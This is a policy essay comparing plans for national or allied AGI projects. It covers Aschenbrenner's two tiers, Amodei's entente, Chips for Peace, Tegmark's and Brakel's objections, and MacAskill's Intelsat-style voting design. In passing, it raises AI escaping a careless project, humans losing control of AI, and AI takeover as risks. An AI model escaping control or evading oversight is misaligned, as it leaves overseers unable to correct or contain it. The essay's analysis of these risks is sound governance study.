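Hastings-Woodhouse would put research on verification outside the project's secret core, perhaps at Sandia, one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Staff there would need less strict clearances, so they could work with a British program on AI safeguards and with others abroad. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on verification in 1988, when they jointly tested seismic methods for checking limits on nuclear tests while still competing in nuclear weapons.

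She also wants a plan in case the project finds a danger and pauses. The US government would tell China about the danger, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and seek a nonproliferation treaty. Officials would have to decide in advance what they could declassify, or they might spend the pause arguing about it.

Military ownership would make cooperation harder. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, and CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes proposals to put public-private datacenters on its bases. Bases have idle land, but a partner country's engineers would need the armed forces' permission to enter, and their government would have to justify joining an American military program to its own public. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with power to block training runs. An ally could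 more plausibly ask for an observer on such a board. She does not propose one, however, and leaves negotiations with other countries to others in government. Putting the Department of Energy in charge would not fully separate the program from the military, since the department also runs the country's nuclear weapons facilities.

Foreign staff are harder to avoid. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. They want the project to check closely where staff have relatives and where they have traveled, but they also want to expand a program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners. If the project excluded all non-citizens, it would lose much of its talent, and allies would have fewer people who understood its work well enough to help supervise it later. Hiring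 allied citizens would keep that expertise available, though as employees of the American project they would not represent their governments.

Putting datacenters abroad could reassure partners but would reduce American control. The Harris brothers prefer remote sites in the American interior. Brookings warns that datacenters abroad would fall under foreign law and give host governments leverage over American decisions. A partner might want that leverage so that it could interfere if Washington broke its promises. But only host countries would gain it, and the deals President Trump announced in May 2025 were with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are not democracies, the kind of partners Aschenbrenner and Amodei want. Datacenters abroad may also be at risk of attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenter facilities in the Middle East.

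*Should there be just one western AGI project?* tentatively concludes that centralizing development in a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. The danger is greater for other countries than for Americans, since their citizens could not vote out the officials in charge or turn to a competing American supplier.

A later government could reverse some of these choices more easily than others. Congress could move the project from the Army to a civilian agency, and a president could declassify research. Chips and buildings would take longer to change. Harris and Harris emphasize that chips take years to design and that upgrading an existing datacenter probably would not make it as secure as they want. But they recommend developing add-on devices that could make chips already in use easier to monitor. If those devices failed, a government that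 wanted to let foreign inspectors check its largest datacenters might first have to replace millions of chips.

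## Plans for an allied lead followed by terms for other countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who wrote *Chips for Peace*, give other countries a larger role than plans for a purely national program do. In each of their plans, the United States and friendly democracies use an advantage in AI to offer other countries the benefits of the technology in exchange for limits on what those countries build themselves. The three writers disagree about how large an advantage the allies need before making the offer, and about what China would have to accept. All three published between June and October 2024, shortly before the Commission recommended a program without such an offer.

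### Aschenbrenner's two tiers

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power for the government project, and a coalition of democracies to form around it. On his timetable, the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. The project would first work on defense, protecting infrastructure and armed forces from superhuman hacking, guarding its own datacenters and looking for ways to counter new biological weapons. Companies would develop civilian uses only once "the initial peril has passed". He wants to share the peaceful benefits with other countries, which might therefore wait years for them.

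Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a prediction, though it covers less than his timetable suggests. He considers a government project inevitable but calls the international coalition a "free variable", like the date when Washington steps in and the competence of the people it puts in charge. Near the start of the chapter, he somewhat inconsistently lists the coalition among the things that will happen "one way or another". His terms for allies and outsiders are recommendations about what "we" should do, so a reader could accept his forecast of a government project and reject his diplomacy, or do the opposite.

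The inner tier is the pact modelled on the Quebec Agreement, with Britain, Japan, South Korea, the members of NATO and other close democratic allies. Taiwan is not on the list, although the project would depend on its chip factories. Aschenbrenner acknowledges Taiwan's exposure elsewhere, comparing the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium lay in Berlin in 1960.

Aschenbrenner expects the allies to coordinate with Washington on safety and military questions and to provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence, but he doesn't explain how they would do so. Britain and the United States could both tell if anyone had violated the Quebec Agreement by dropping a bomb, but an ally could not so easily tell whether an American superintelligence had broken into a rival's networks or designed a new weapon. He also wants the datacenters in the United States, where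 no ally could physically shut them down. The concrete checks he suggests are domestic ones, Senate confirmation of the project's key officials and a role for Congress.

The outer tier would admit non-democracies. Aschenbrenner hopes to bring a broad coalition under "a US-led umbrella" by sharing benefits and having the United States promise not to use superintelligence offensively, though nobody in the plan has the power to enforce that promise. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but in his plan the United States would lead in developing the nonproliferation regime, enforce it and, if necessary, impose it. The project would prevent Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to build weapons with which they could hold the world hostage. It would also shut down any AI that escaped from a careless project elsewhere.

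### What Aschenbrenner would offer China

Aschenbrenner sets out terms for China in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he first argues that even a short lead could give a decisive military advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition roughly matched Iraq in troops and tanks but had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because AI would do decades of military research in that time. He thinks even nuclear deterrents might fail, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

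The comparison with the Gulf War is weaker than it looks, because by 1991 the coalition had spent years building its weapons and training soldiers to use them, whereas a superintelligence would at first produce only designs. For a similar advantage, factories would have to turn those designs into weapons almost as fast as the AI produced them. Aschenbrenner therefore also expects robots to automate manufacturing. He acknowledges frictions, but thinks a fast enough intelligence explosion could make a lead of months decisive, for example through hacking that disables a rival's forces.

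This belief also leads him to call a safety treaty with China "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that military and economic dominance is at stake, which would give each a strong motive for "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence in breach of the agreement. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. When each side has 5,000, a cheat who secretly builds another 100 gains almost nothing, but if both had disarmed completely, the same 100 would be decisive. A ban on superintelligence would resemble complete disarmament, since whoever broke it first could win outright.

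Aschenbrenner's argument against a treaty depends largely on whether a country could get far by cheating before anyone noticed. A treaty partner could probably see a giant new datacenter being built, but would have more trouble detecting that an existing one had switched from permitted to forbidden work. His argument is therefore stronger against a treaty that leaves large datacenters running than against one that also limits how many chips each side has, a difference he does not discuss.

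Aschenbrenner has no faith in a treaty between equals, so his plan relies on the United States having a lead of perhaps two years. The country could use part of that lead, for instance, to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion and make sure its systems were under control. He expects that it would race ahead without pausing if its lead were only two months.

Aschenbrenner would make China an offer only when "it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. He expects China to agree because it would have no better option, and he wants to make the offer partly to prevent a desperate military attack on Western AI projects.

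The timing of the offer works against that last aim. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner describes a limited window in which a state that is falling behind has a strong incentive to disable the leader's datacenters before the lead becomes permanent. Chinese leaders who could see that the United States was about to win would be in that window and would not yet have been offered terms. If the offer came earlier, they might refuse it because they still hoped to win. Aschenbrenner does not suggest it, but Washington could publish its terms years ahead and deliver on them later, so that Beijing would at least know what losing would mean.

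The promise of noninterference is a large concession given his fears. He warns that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent by giving it robotic police that never refuse an order and near-perfect lie detection to find dissenters. He would still leave the Chinese government in place and give it access to peaceful AI. Restrictions like those planned for the outer tier might keep such tools from China. But if an outside power checked how the Chinese police used AI, it would be interfering in China's affairs, so he could not easily keep both promises.

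### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no similar reason to expect it to advance democracy, peace or freedom, and he thinks better propaganda and surveillance could help autocrats. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms. He calls the entente his "current guess" at how to do this and credits the idea to a then-forthcoming RAND paper.

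The coalition would gain its lead by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI if they supported its strategy of promoting democracy.

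Amodei does not name the coalition's members. It starts with democracies, but he does not say that a country must be a democracy to receive the benefits, only that it must support the strategy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they too would be better off accepting. They would give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a fight with a superior foe. Amodei wants these offers made during the contest and counts on them to help decide it, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer to China comes after the contest is decided.

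The benefits offered to countries that support the coalition could be very valuable. Earlier in the essay, Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20 percent a year, which would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in the same period. But he also says there that rich countries have a moral duty not to leave the developing world out, and he does not explain how this fits with making the benefits conditional on political support. Withholding a malaria vaccine from a poor country that sided with China would violate that duty, but sending it anyway would leave the coalition with less to bargain with.

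Amodei also seems to want a smaller military advantage than Aschenbrenner does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares the two using Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", an advantage great enough for complete world domination. Aschenbrenner writes of a decisive economic and military advantage, while Amodei combines military superiority with economic leverage. Amodei's version could amount to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, which would leave a rival some room to bargain.

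Amodei asks for close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments. His entente strategy does not require nationalization, and he does not propose merging the companies or putting their researchers in a government project. The strategy might be compatible with a government crash program, but he doesn't call for one.

Amodei's end state would probably worry Beijing more than Aschenbrenner's. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He also wants democracies to win the information war inside autocracies, with channels that censors cannot block and AI advisers that help dissidents. One of his examples is Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Aschenbrenner promises Chinese leaders that the United States will leave them alone, whereas Amodei offers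 them prosperity in a world designed to loosen their hold on power. They would have little reason to accept Amodei's offer unless they thought resistance was hopeless.

### What Amodei kept and changed in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the new essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements and work. It is consistent on chips, since Amodei still wants to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, which he calls perhaps the most important single action available. He also still wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, and says a coalition with the predominant share of powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and "contain" them.

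However, in 2024 he wanted the lead mainly so that democracies could set the terms, whereas in 2026 he describes it mainly as a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully, which brings him close to Aschenbrenner. He thinks chip controls can delay China by a few years at most, because it will eventually make its own chips.

This essay largely drops the offer to share benefits with other countries. Amodei lists five defenses against governments or others who might use AI to seize power, and none includes such an offer. He also takes a more coercive approach, calling for democracies to use AI in intelligence work to "disrupt and degrade" autocracies from the inside. He raises the possibility that autocracy will no longer be an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official may find less to negotiate over in this essay than in the one from 2024.

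Amodei also worries much more about the coalition's own members. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might misuse it for power, because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a leader could get around the usual safeguards. He would let democracies use AI for national defense except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries, and he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at their own citizens. He wants to build on these limits to create an international taboo that would treat some uses of powerful AI as crimes against humanity. The taboo would apply to the coalition as well as its rivals, but he proposes no court or inspectorate to uphold it.

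He remains skeptical of most international cooperation on AI. The main exception is biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want terrorists to start a plague. He still does not propose nationalization. He would manage the race among companies in democracies through industry standards and a common legal framework, and he wants firm limits on the companies' ties to governments.

Amodei's position changed again later in the year. In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China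 joining at "very low", which seems to be about what he expected before, but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also doubted that a halt would last, and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

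The September essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of datacenters abroad. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei has a reason to combine chip controls with a proposed slowdown, because the controls slow China whether or not it agrees to anything. But a government that hears both proposals at once can easily conclude that only China is meant to slow down.

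### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, starts from the allies' existing advantage in semiconductors. By his count, the United States and its democratic partners in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the supply chain. Their share includes the Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines that a US program would need, South Korea's Samsung, which is one of TSMC's few competitors, and key patents or other inputs from Japan, Germany and Britain. These countries could offer terms to other countries without waiting to see who builds AGI.

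Under O'Keefe's framework, members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities before release, and models without any would stay outside the framework. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing.
- They would share the benefits, especially with countries in the Global South. The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute.
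- They would keep high-risk AI away from non-members through export controls, protection of model weights and perhaps mechanisms built into the chips.

The three commitments support one another. Shared benefits compensate a country for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop a country outside the framework from using looser rules to attract AI companies. Membership would be open to most states willing to accept all three.

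O'Keefe gives recipients more influence over the benefits than Aschenbrenner or Amodei does. Recipients would take the lead in deciding what they wanted, and could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash. He warns that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the arrangement and keep them. Access to models in somebody else's datacenter is the safest benefit for the allies because they can cut it off, but this also leaves the recipient most dependent on them. O'Keefe presents it as an unsolved problem to design benefits that empower recipient countries and still hold up if those countries defect.

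An intergovernmental organization would publish safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe compares this with the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and has its members assess one another. The organization's experts would carry out inspections, members would review each other, and powerful states would use their own intelligence services to find violations. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier chips and software. The export controls might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. O'Keefe expects the allies to eventually want procedures that restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members.

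A crash program would undermine this plan. O'Keefe thinks it works best when private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. He notes that a state may be less willing to regulate its own AI projects than those of its companies. If the US government ran a secret AGI project, it would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out of its own laboratories while asking other members to let them in.

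O'Keefe leaves China's membership undecided. China is trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the allies, and he thinks its success would seriously weaken the framework unless China joined. The threat of expulsion would mean little to a country that could buy Chinese chips instead.

### Where each plan stops

| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | Democratic allies in an inner pact; others, including non-democracies, in an outer tier; China once it has clearly lost | Democracies first, then countries that support their strategy, and finally their adversaries | Most states that accept the rules; China undecided |
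| **What they exchange** | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no attack, for giving up superintelligence projects | Benefits and safety from a superior foe, for political support and an end to competition | Benefits and access to chips, for safety regulation and export controls |
| **Who enforces it** | The United States | The coalition, through military superiority and chip controls | National regulators, backed by inspections, peer review and the threat of expulsion |
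| **When the handover happens** | No date or step | No date or step | Shared standards from the start, but no transfer of control over AI projects |

Aschenbrenner's plan goes no further than an American umbrella, under which other countries accept American limits and receive American benefits. The United States keeps command of the project throughout. He wants allies to act as a check on it but describes no decision they could block, apart from any veto over use that the Quebec model would give them.

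Amodei's account ends when the last adversary accepts the bargain. By then the coalition might include nearly every country, but this would not necessarily amount to world governance, because countries can join an arrangement without gaining any authority in it. Amodei does not say whether new members would vote on anything, or whether the founding democracies would keep the most powerful systems for themselves. In 2024 he hoped those democracies could turn their superiority into "a durable advantage", so he was not planning for them to give it up.

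O'Keefe's proposal comes closer to a handover, because an international organization would write standards and send inspectors from the start. It would not regulate AI companies directly, since he thinks states would not yet trust it with that much power. The allies would share authority over safety rules, but each AI system would stay under the control of a company or a national government.

In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which governed exports of advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule split the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. This was the kind of tiered system Aschenbrenner and O'Keefe had in mind, but the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect and use a simpler framework.

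*A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined an American-led diplomatic framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Qatar is a monarchy, so the American-led coalition already includes a kind of government that Amodei's proposed coalition would initially leave out. A country that joins for investment and chips may have no interest in promoting democracy.

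### Tegmark's objection to racing at all

In October 2024, Max Tegmark rejected what he called "the AGI entente delusion" in *The Hopium Wars*. He makes the same "suicide race" argument that he used a month later against the Commission's proposal, but here he contrasts such a race with an arms race, in which the winner at least ends up better off than the loser. He adds that an entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that losing control is possible and merely predict that they will avoid it.

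Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than rogue machines might still choose to race. A commenter called Noosphere89 raised this possibility under the post, and another expressed the dispute as a formula:

P(permanent authoritarianism) = P(permanent authoritarianism | people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Two people who agree on the first term on the right can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the second. Suppose, with invented figures, an entente cuts the chance of permanent authoritarianism from 60 to 20 percent in worlds where people keep control, but the faster race lowers the chance of keeping control by 20 percentage points.

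| | People keep control | Permanent authoritarianism | Loss of control | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, no entente | 90% | 54% | 10% | 64% |
| Optimist, entente | 70% | 14% | 30% | 44% |
| Pessimist, no entente | 30% | 18% | 70% | 88% |
| Pessimist, entente | 10% | 2% | 90% | 92% |

On these figures, the entente is clearly worthwhile for the optimist and slightly harmful for the pessimist, even though both agree about its effects. Its supporters can also deny the 20-point loss. Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, the autocracies would continue, so the world would face much the same danger of losing control without the entente. The disagreement is therefore partly about AI and partly about what China would do.

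Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that even someone who thinks authoritarianism is far more likely than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He said the United States and China could instead develop powerful AI that they can control, and keep deterring each other as they do today. This is a good answer if China would also hold back. Another commenter asked him what the United States should do if it became clear that China would not, which is the situation the entente is meant for.

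Under Tegmark's alternative, each country would first adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries do for medicines and aircraft. Companies would have to show with numbers that their systems were safe, as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. AGI would not meet these standards until someone learned to control it. The United States and China would then harmonize their standards and jointly "strong-arm" the rest of the world into following. Smaller countries would have no more say than under Aschenbrenner's proposal, and two countries would enforce the rules instead of one.

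The commenters also doubted that regulators could distinguish permitted "tool AI" from AGI. One noted that an assistant that seems harmless could help somebody build something far more dangerous. Tegmark answered that the standards would presumably ban unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones. Another commenter was unsure whether even OpenAI's o1-preview, then a new model, would qualify as tool AI. Companies have since released much more capable and general systems, so under a strict version of Tegmark's standard they would probably have to withdraw products people already use.

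### Brakel's case for working with China

Mark Brakel, the policy director of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, responds to Aschenbrenner in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024). He quotes Aschenbrenner's admission that controlling systems much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem" and concludes that the United States may not be able to win the race in any useful sense. He adds that if superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would probably attack first rather than submit.

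Brakel also offers evidence that Beijing might cooperate. In 2024, Chinese universities and other institutions launched an AI safety network. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, had warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity, and so had Xue Lan, who chaired the state's expert committee on AI governance. In June, President Xi Jinping sent Yao a letter of praise, and in July he gave AI risk a prominent place at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Brakel acknowledges that others in China opposed restraint, including the science minister and the head of a state-backed program to develop AGI.

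This shows that some influential people in China took the danger seriously in 2024, but not that China would give up a chance at superintelligence. A letter of praise commits a president to very little. Aschenbrenner could accept all of Brakel's evidence and still reply that a leader who understands the danger of superintelligence will also understand what could be gained from it. Brakel's immediate proposals were modest. He wanted Western countries to keep including China at two meetings, in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, where technical experts could discuss safety tests and company obligations.

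The United States and China could cooperate in limited ways of that kind while still racing each other. Researchers at RAND, whose forthcoming paper Amodei had credited for the idea of an entente, later wrote that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid bad outcomes, though they thought it would take deliberate, carefully calibrated diplomacy. The two governments could agree to warn each other about accidents, or to keep AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Amodei's exception for biological weapons already allows something similar. Brakel and Aschenbrenner disagree about a much harder bargain, in which both countries would stop short of superintelligence.

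### Does hawkish language bring the race about?

*Against Aschenbrenner* disputes his claim that he is only describing what will happen. The essay calls his account "performative", meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it describes. It draws on Nathan A. Sears, who studied why governments did too little about existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears concluded that leaders who presented these as national security threats repeatedly won out over those who presented them as dangers to all humanity. A government that thinks in terms of national security turns to military force and deterrence, and can then mistake an agreement with its rival for surrender.

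Aschenbrenner can reasonably reply that he expects officials to treat superintelligence as a security matter once they see what it can do, whatever anyone has written about it. If the US government is going to step in anyway, he thinks it should do so early enough to secure the laboratories and prepare. Forecasters who kept quiet for fear of encouraging a race might also leave the government unprepared for one.

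There is little evidence that *Situational Awareness* influenced the Commission's recommendation. Brakel notes that Ivanka Trump shared the essay in September 2024, so it did reach people close to power. The Commission made its recommendation two months later, but the timing does not prove influence. Dubach's check of the forecasts showed that the world Aschenbrenner described had not yet come about by May 2026.

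The reaction to Amodei's September 2026 essay is a more direct example. Amodei argued for a slowdown that would make everyone safer, but also asked Washington to withhold chips from China. According to Stan, Beijing responded by calling the plan a Cold War script. China might have refused a slowdown even without the chip controls, but Amodei did not propose that.

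## Giving allies votes inside a US-led project

William MacAskill's plan gives allies votes in the project that builds AGI from the day it starts. None of the plans for an allied lead gives Britain, Japan or any other ally a vote, apart from the veto over use that Aschenbrenner's wartime model implies. MacAskill took the idea from Intelsat, whose members acquired votes along with their share of a satellite network. The United States began with a majority of Intelsat's votes and ended with less than a fifth of the organization.

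### How Intelsat worked

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, but the United States led in communications satellites. President Kennedy promised Congress a global satellite system in the same speech in which he promised a moon landing. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own system, mainly for rich countries. The government wanted one that reached the developing countries where it was competing with Moscow for influence. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other nations.

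The United States could have built the satellites alone, and no ally had pressed it hard to share them. Forethought argues that Washington chose to share them mainly because a cooperative system had propaganda value that an imposed one would have lacked. The system also required other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival, realized they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc instead. The parties signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

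Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each member paid a percentage of the estimated $200 million cost and received the same percentage of the satellites and the votes. The United States had about 60 percent because the shares were based on expected long-distance telephone traffic. COMSAT, which represented the United States, also managed the system.

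With 60 percent of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, required 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's own share, so the United States needed partners however large its share was. If the members had not agreed on certain urgent matters after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

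When new countries joined, existing members' shares shrank, but the newcomers' combined share could not exceed 17 percent. According to Forethought, this cap guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. It required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which the members hoped would take effect by January 1970. American negotiators expected to lose influence then, so they wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. But they cared most about early decisions, such as the type of satellite, and were willing to give up later influence in order to control them.

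Intelsat's permanent arrangements took effect in February 1973, three years late. They capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT after a transition lasting until 1979. By 1996 the American stake was 19 percent, still the largest among 139 member countries, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 2000 Congress passed a law calling for full privatization, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), and Intelsat became a private company the next year.

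So the United States handed over control of a strategic technology under a clause it had signed when it was dominant. It did so even though Europe could not launch large communications satellites on its own rockets until Ariane in 1979. But American negotiators had expected their lead to shrink anyway, and the armed forces had separate satellites, so the country's security did not depend on keeping its majority. A government with superintelligence might expect its lead to grow, and would have much more to lose by sharing control.

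### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's version, which he wrote for Forethought, has nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply chain for chips. They would divide the project's equity as follows:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
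|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders | 15% in total | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it in equal national shares and half by population | Not clear |
| Later buyers, including companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could also join later, and might get its equity at a discount in return for providing chip factories.

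The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and it would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Washington could decide most questions alone. The major decisions, which need wider support, include:

- which company builds the AI;
- limits on the values and loyalties its developers give it, for example that it must not be loyal to one country or person;
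- when to deploy a model or release its weights;
- who may join, and which outsiders are in good standing;
- how to enforce the rules, and whether to amend the treaty.

The list does not include starting or pausing a training run, though a safety policy might cover both, and adopting one would require two thirds of the votes. The list also omits the budget, which Intelsat's members controlled jointly. It covers military use only to the extent that such use counts as deployment, and an ally worried about an American superweapon would want the treaty to settle that point.

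Members would also agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project without the project's approval. That limit is about 50 times the computation used to train GPT-4, according to Berg and Ho's figures. Inspectors would check that an approved model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

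MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. A developer without close competitors could pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion, hold back dangerous uses and guard the weights more easily. He admits that larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop.

The monopoly would also depend on countries outside the project. Those that stayed below the training limit and did not attack members would be in good standing. They could trade in AI products and pay to use some of the project's models over the internet, but only members could buy the most advanced chips. Countries in good standing would also receive part of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

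China might not find this attractive. With about a sixth of the world's people, it would receive roughly 0.9 percent of the equity from the reserved 10 percent, though it could join and buy more. Bostrom points out that the original Intelsat did not prevent rivals either, since the Soviet Union set up Intersputnik. Intersputnik stayed small, but China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in communications satellites.

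### A worked vote

Suppose the project has built a model and the United States wants to release its weights. MacAskill does not divide the 15 percent among the eight other founders, so this example uses invented shares: 3 percent each for Britain and Japan; 2 percent each for Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands; and 1 percent each for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also assumes that countries have bought the whole 23 percent and that the reserved 10 percent carries votes, for a total of 100 votes.

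Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. A major decision, such as this one, needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

| Voting yes | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 62 | 6 | Passes | Fails |
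| The same six, plus later members with 5 votes | 67 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| All nine founders | 67 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and every non-founder | 85 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48 | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can therefore block anything, and the rule about founders lets any four of its eight founding partners together block a major decision. MacAskill includes that rule in his main proposal but not in the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States and later members could together outvote all the founding allies, as in the fifth row.

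At the start, the United States could meet the two-thirds requirement alone. Before anyone has bought the 23 percent, it would have 52 of 67 votes (78 percent) if the reserved 10 percent carries no votes, or 52 of 77 (67.5 percent) if it does. The United States could also meet the requirement alone if companies bought the whole 23 percent and their voteless shares did not count toward the total.

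In those cases the founders' rule would be the only check on Washington, and the draft treaty leaves that rule out. This could happen while the project was choosing a company and setting the first limits on the AI's values. Intelsat's members avoided the problem by requiring a fixed margin on top of the largest member's votes. MacAskill could copy that margin or put the founders' rule back into the treaty.

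### The case for it and MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill's most important argument against a US-only project is that it could let one country, or one leader, rule the world with superintelligence. He expects governments that fear losing power to insist on checks before they join. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a majority of a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. If one leader in ten wanted to be a dictator, independently of the others, fewer than one in a thousand groups of nine would have a majority who did.

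That reasoning works best when every country has one vote. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States can make every ordinary decision even if the other eight leaders object, so the group offers protection only on major decisions. A president with dictatorial ambitions would try to have as many decisions as possible treated as ordinary.

Other countries would also regard a joint project as more legitimate, and they would have a formal claim to benefits. Pooling resources might give the members a longer lead, which would allow more time for safety. The drawbacks MacAskill lists include slower decisions, which could let a competitor catch up, and incompetence, which could lead to an AI takeover. Secrets would also be harder to keep with more governments involved. He calls his small founding group unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that the US government would accept less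 influence than he gives it.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the footnoted version of his proposal, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion based only on better software would be fairly mild, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI. He doesn't plan to continue this line of research. These doubts count against any centralized AI development, so they apply at least as strongly to a US-only crash program.

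### Would Washington agree?

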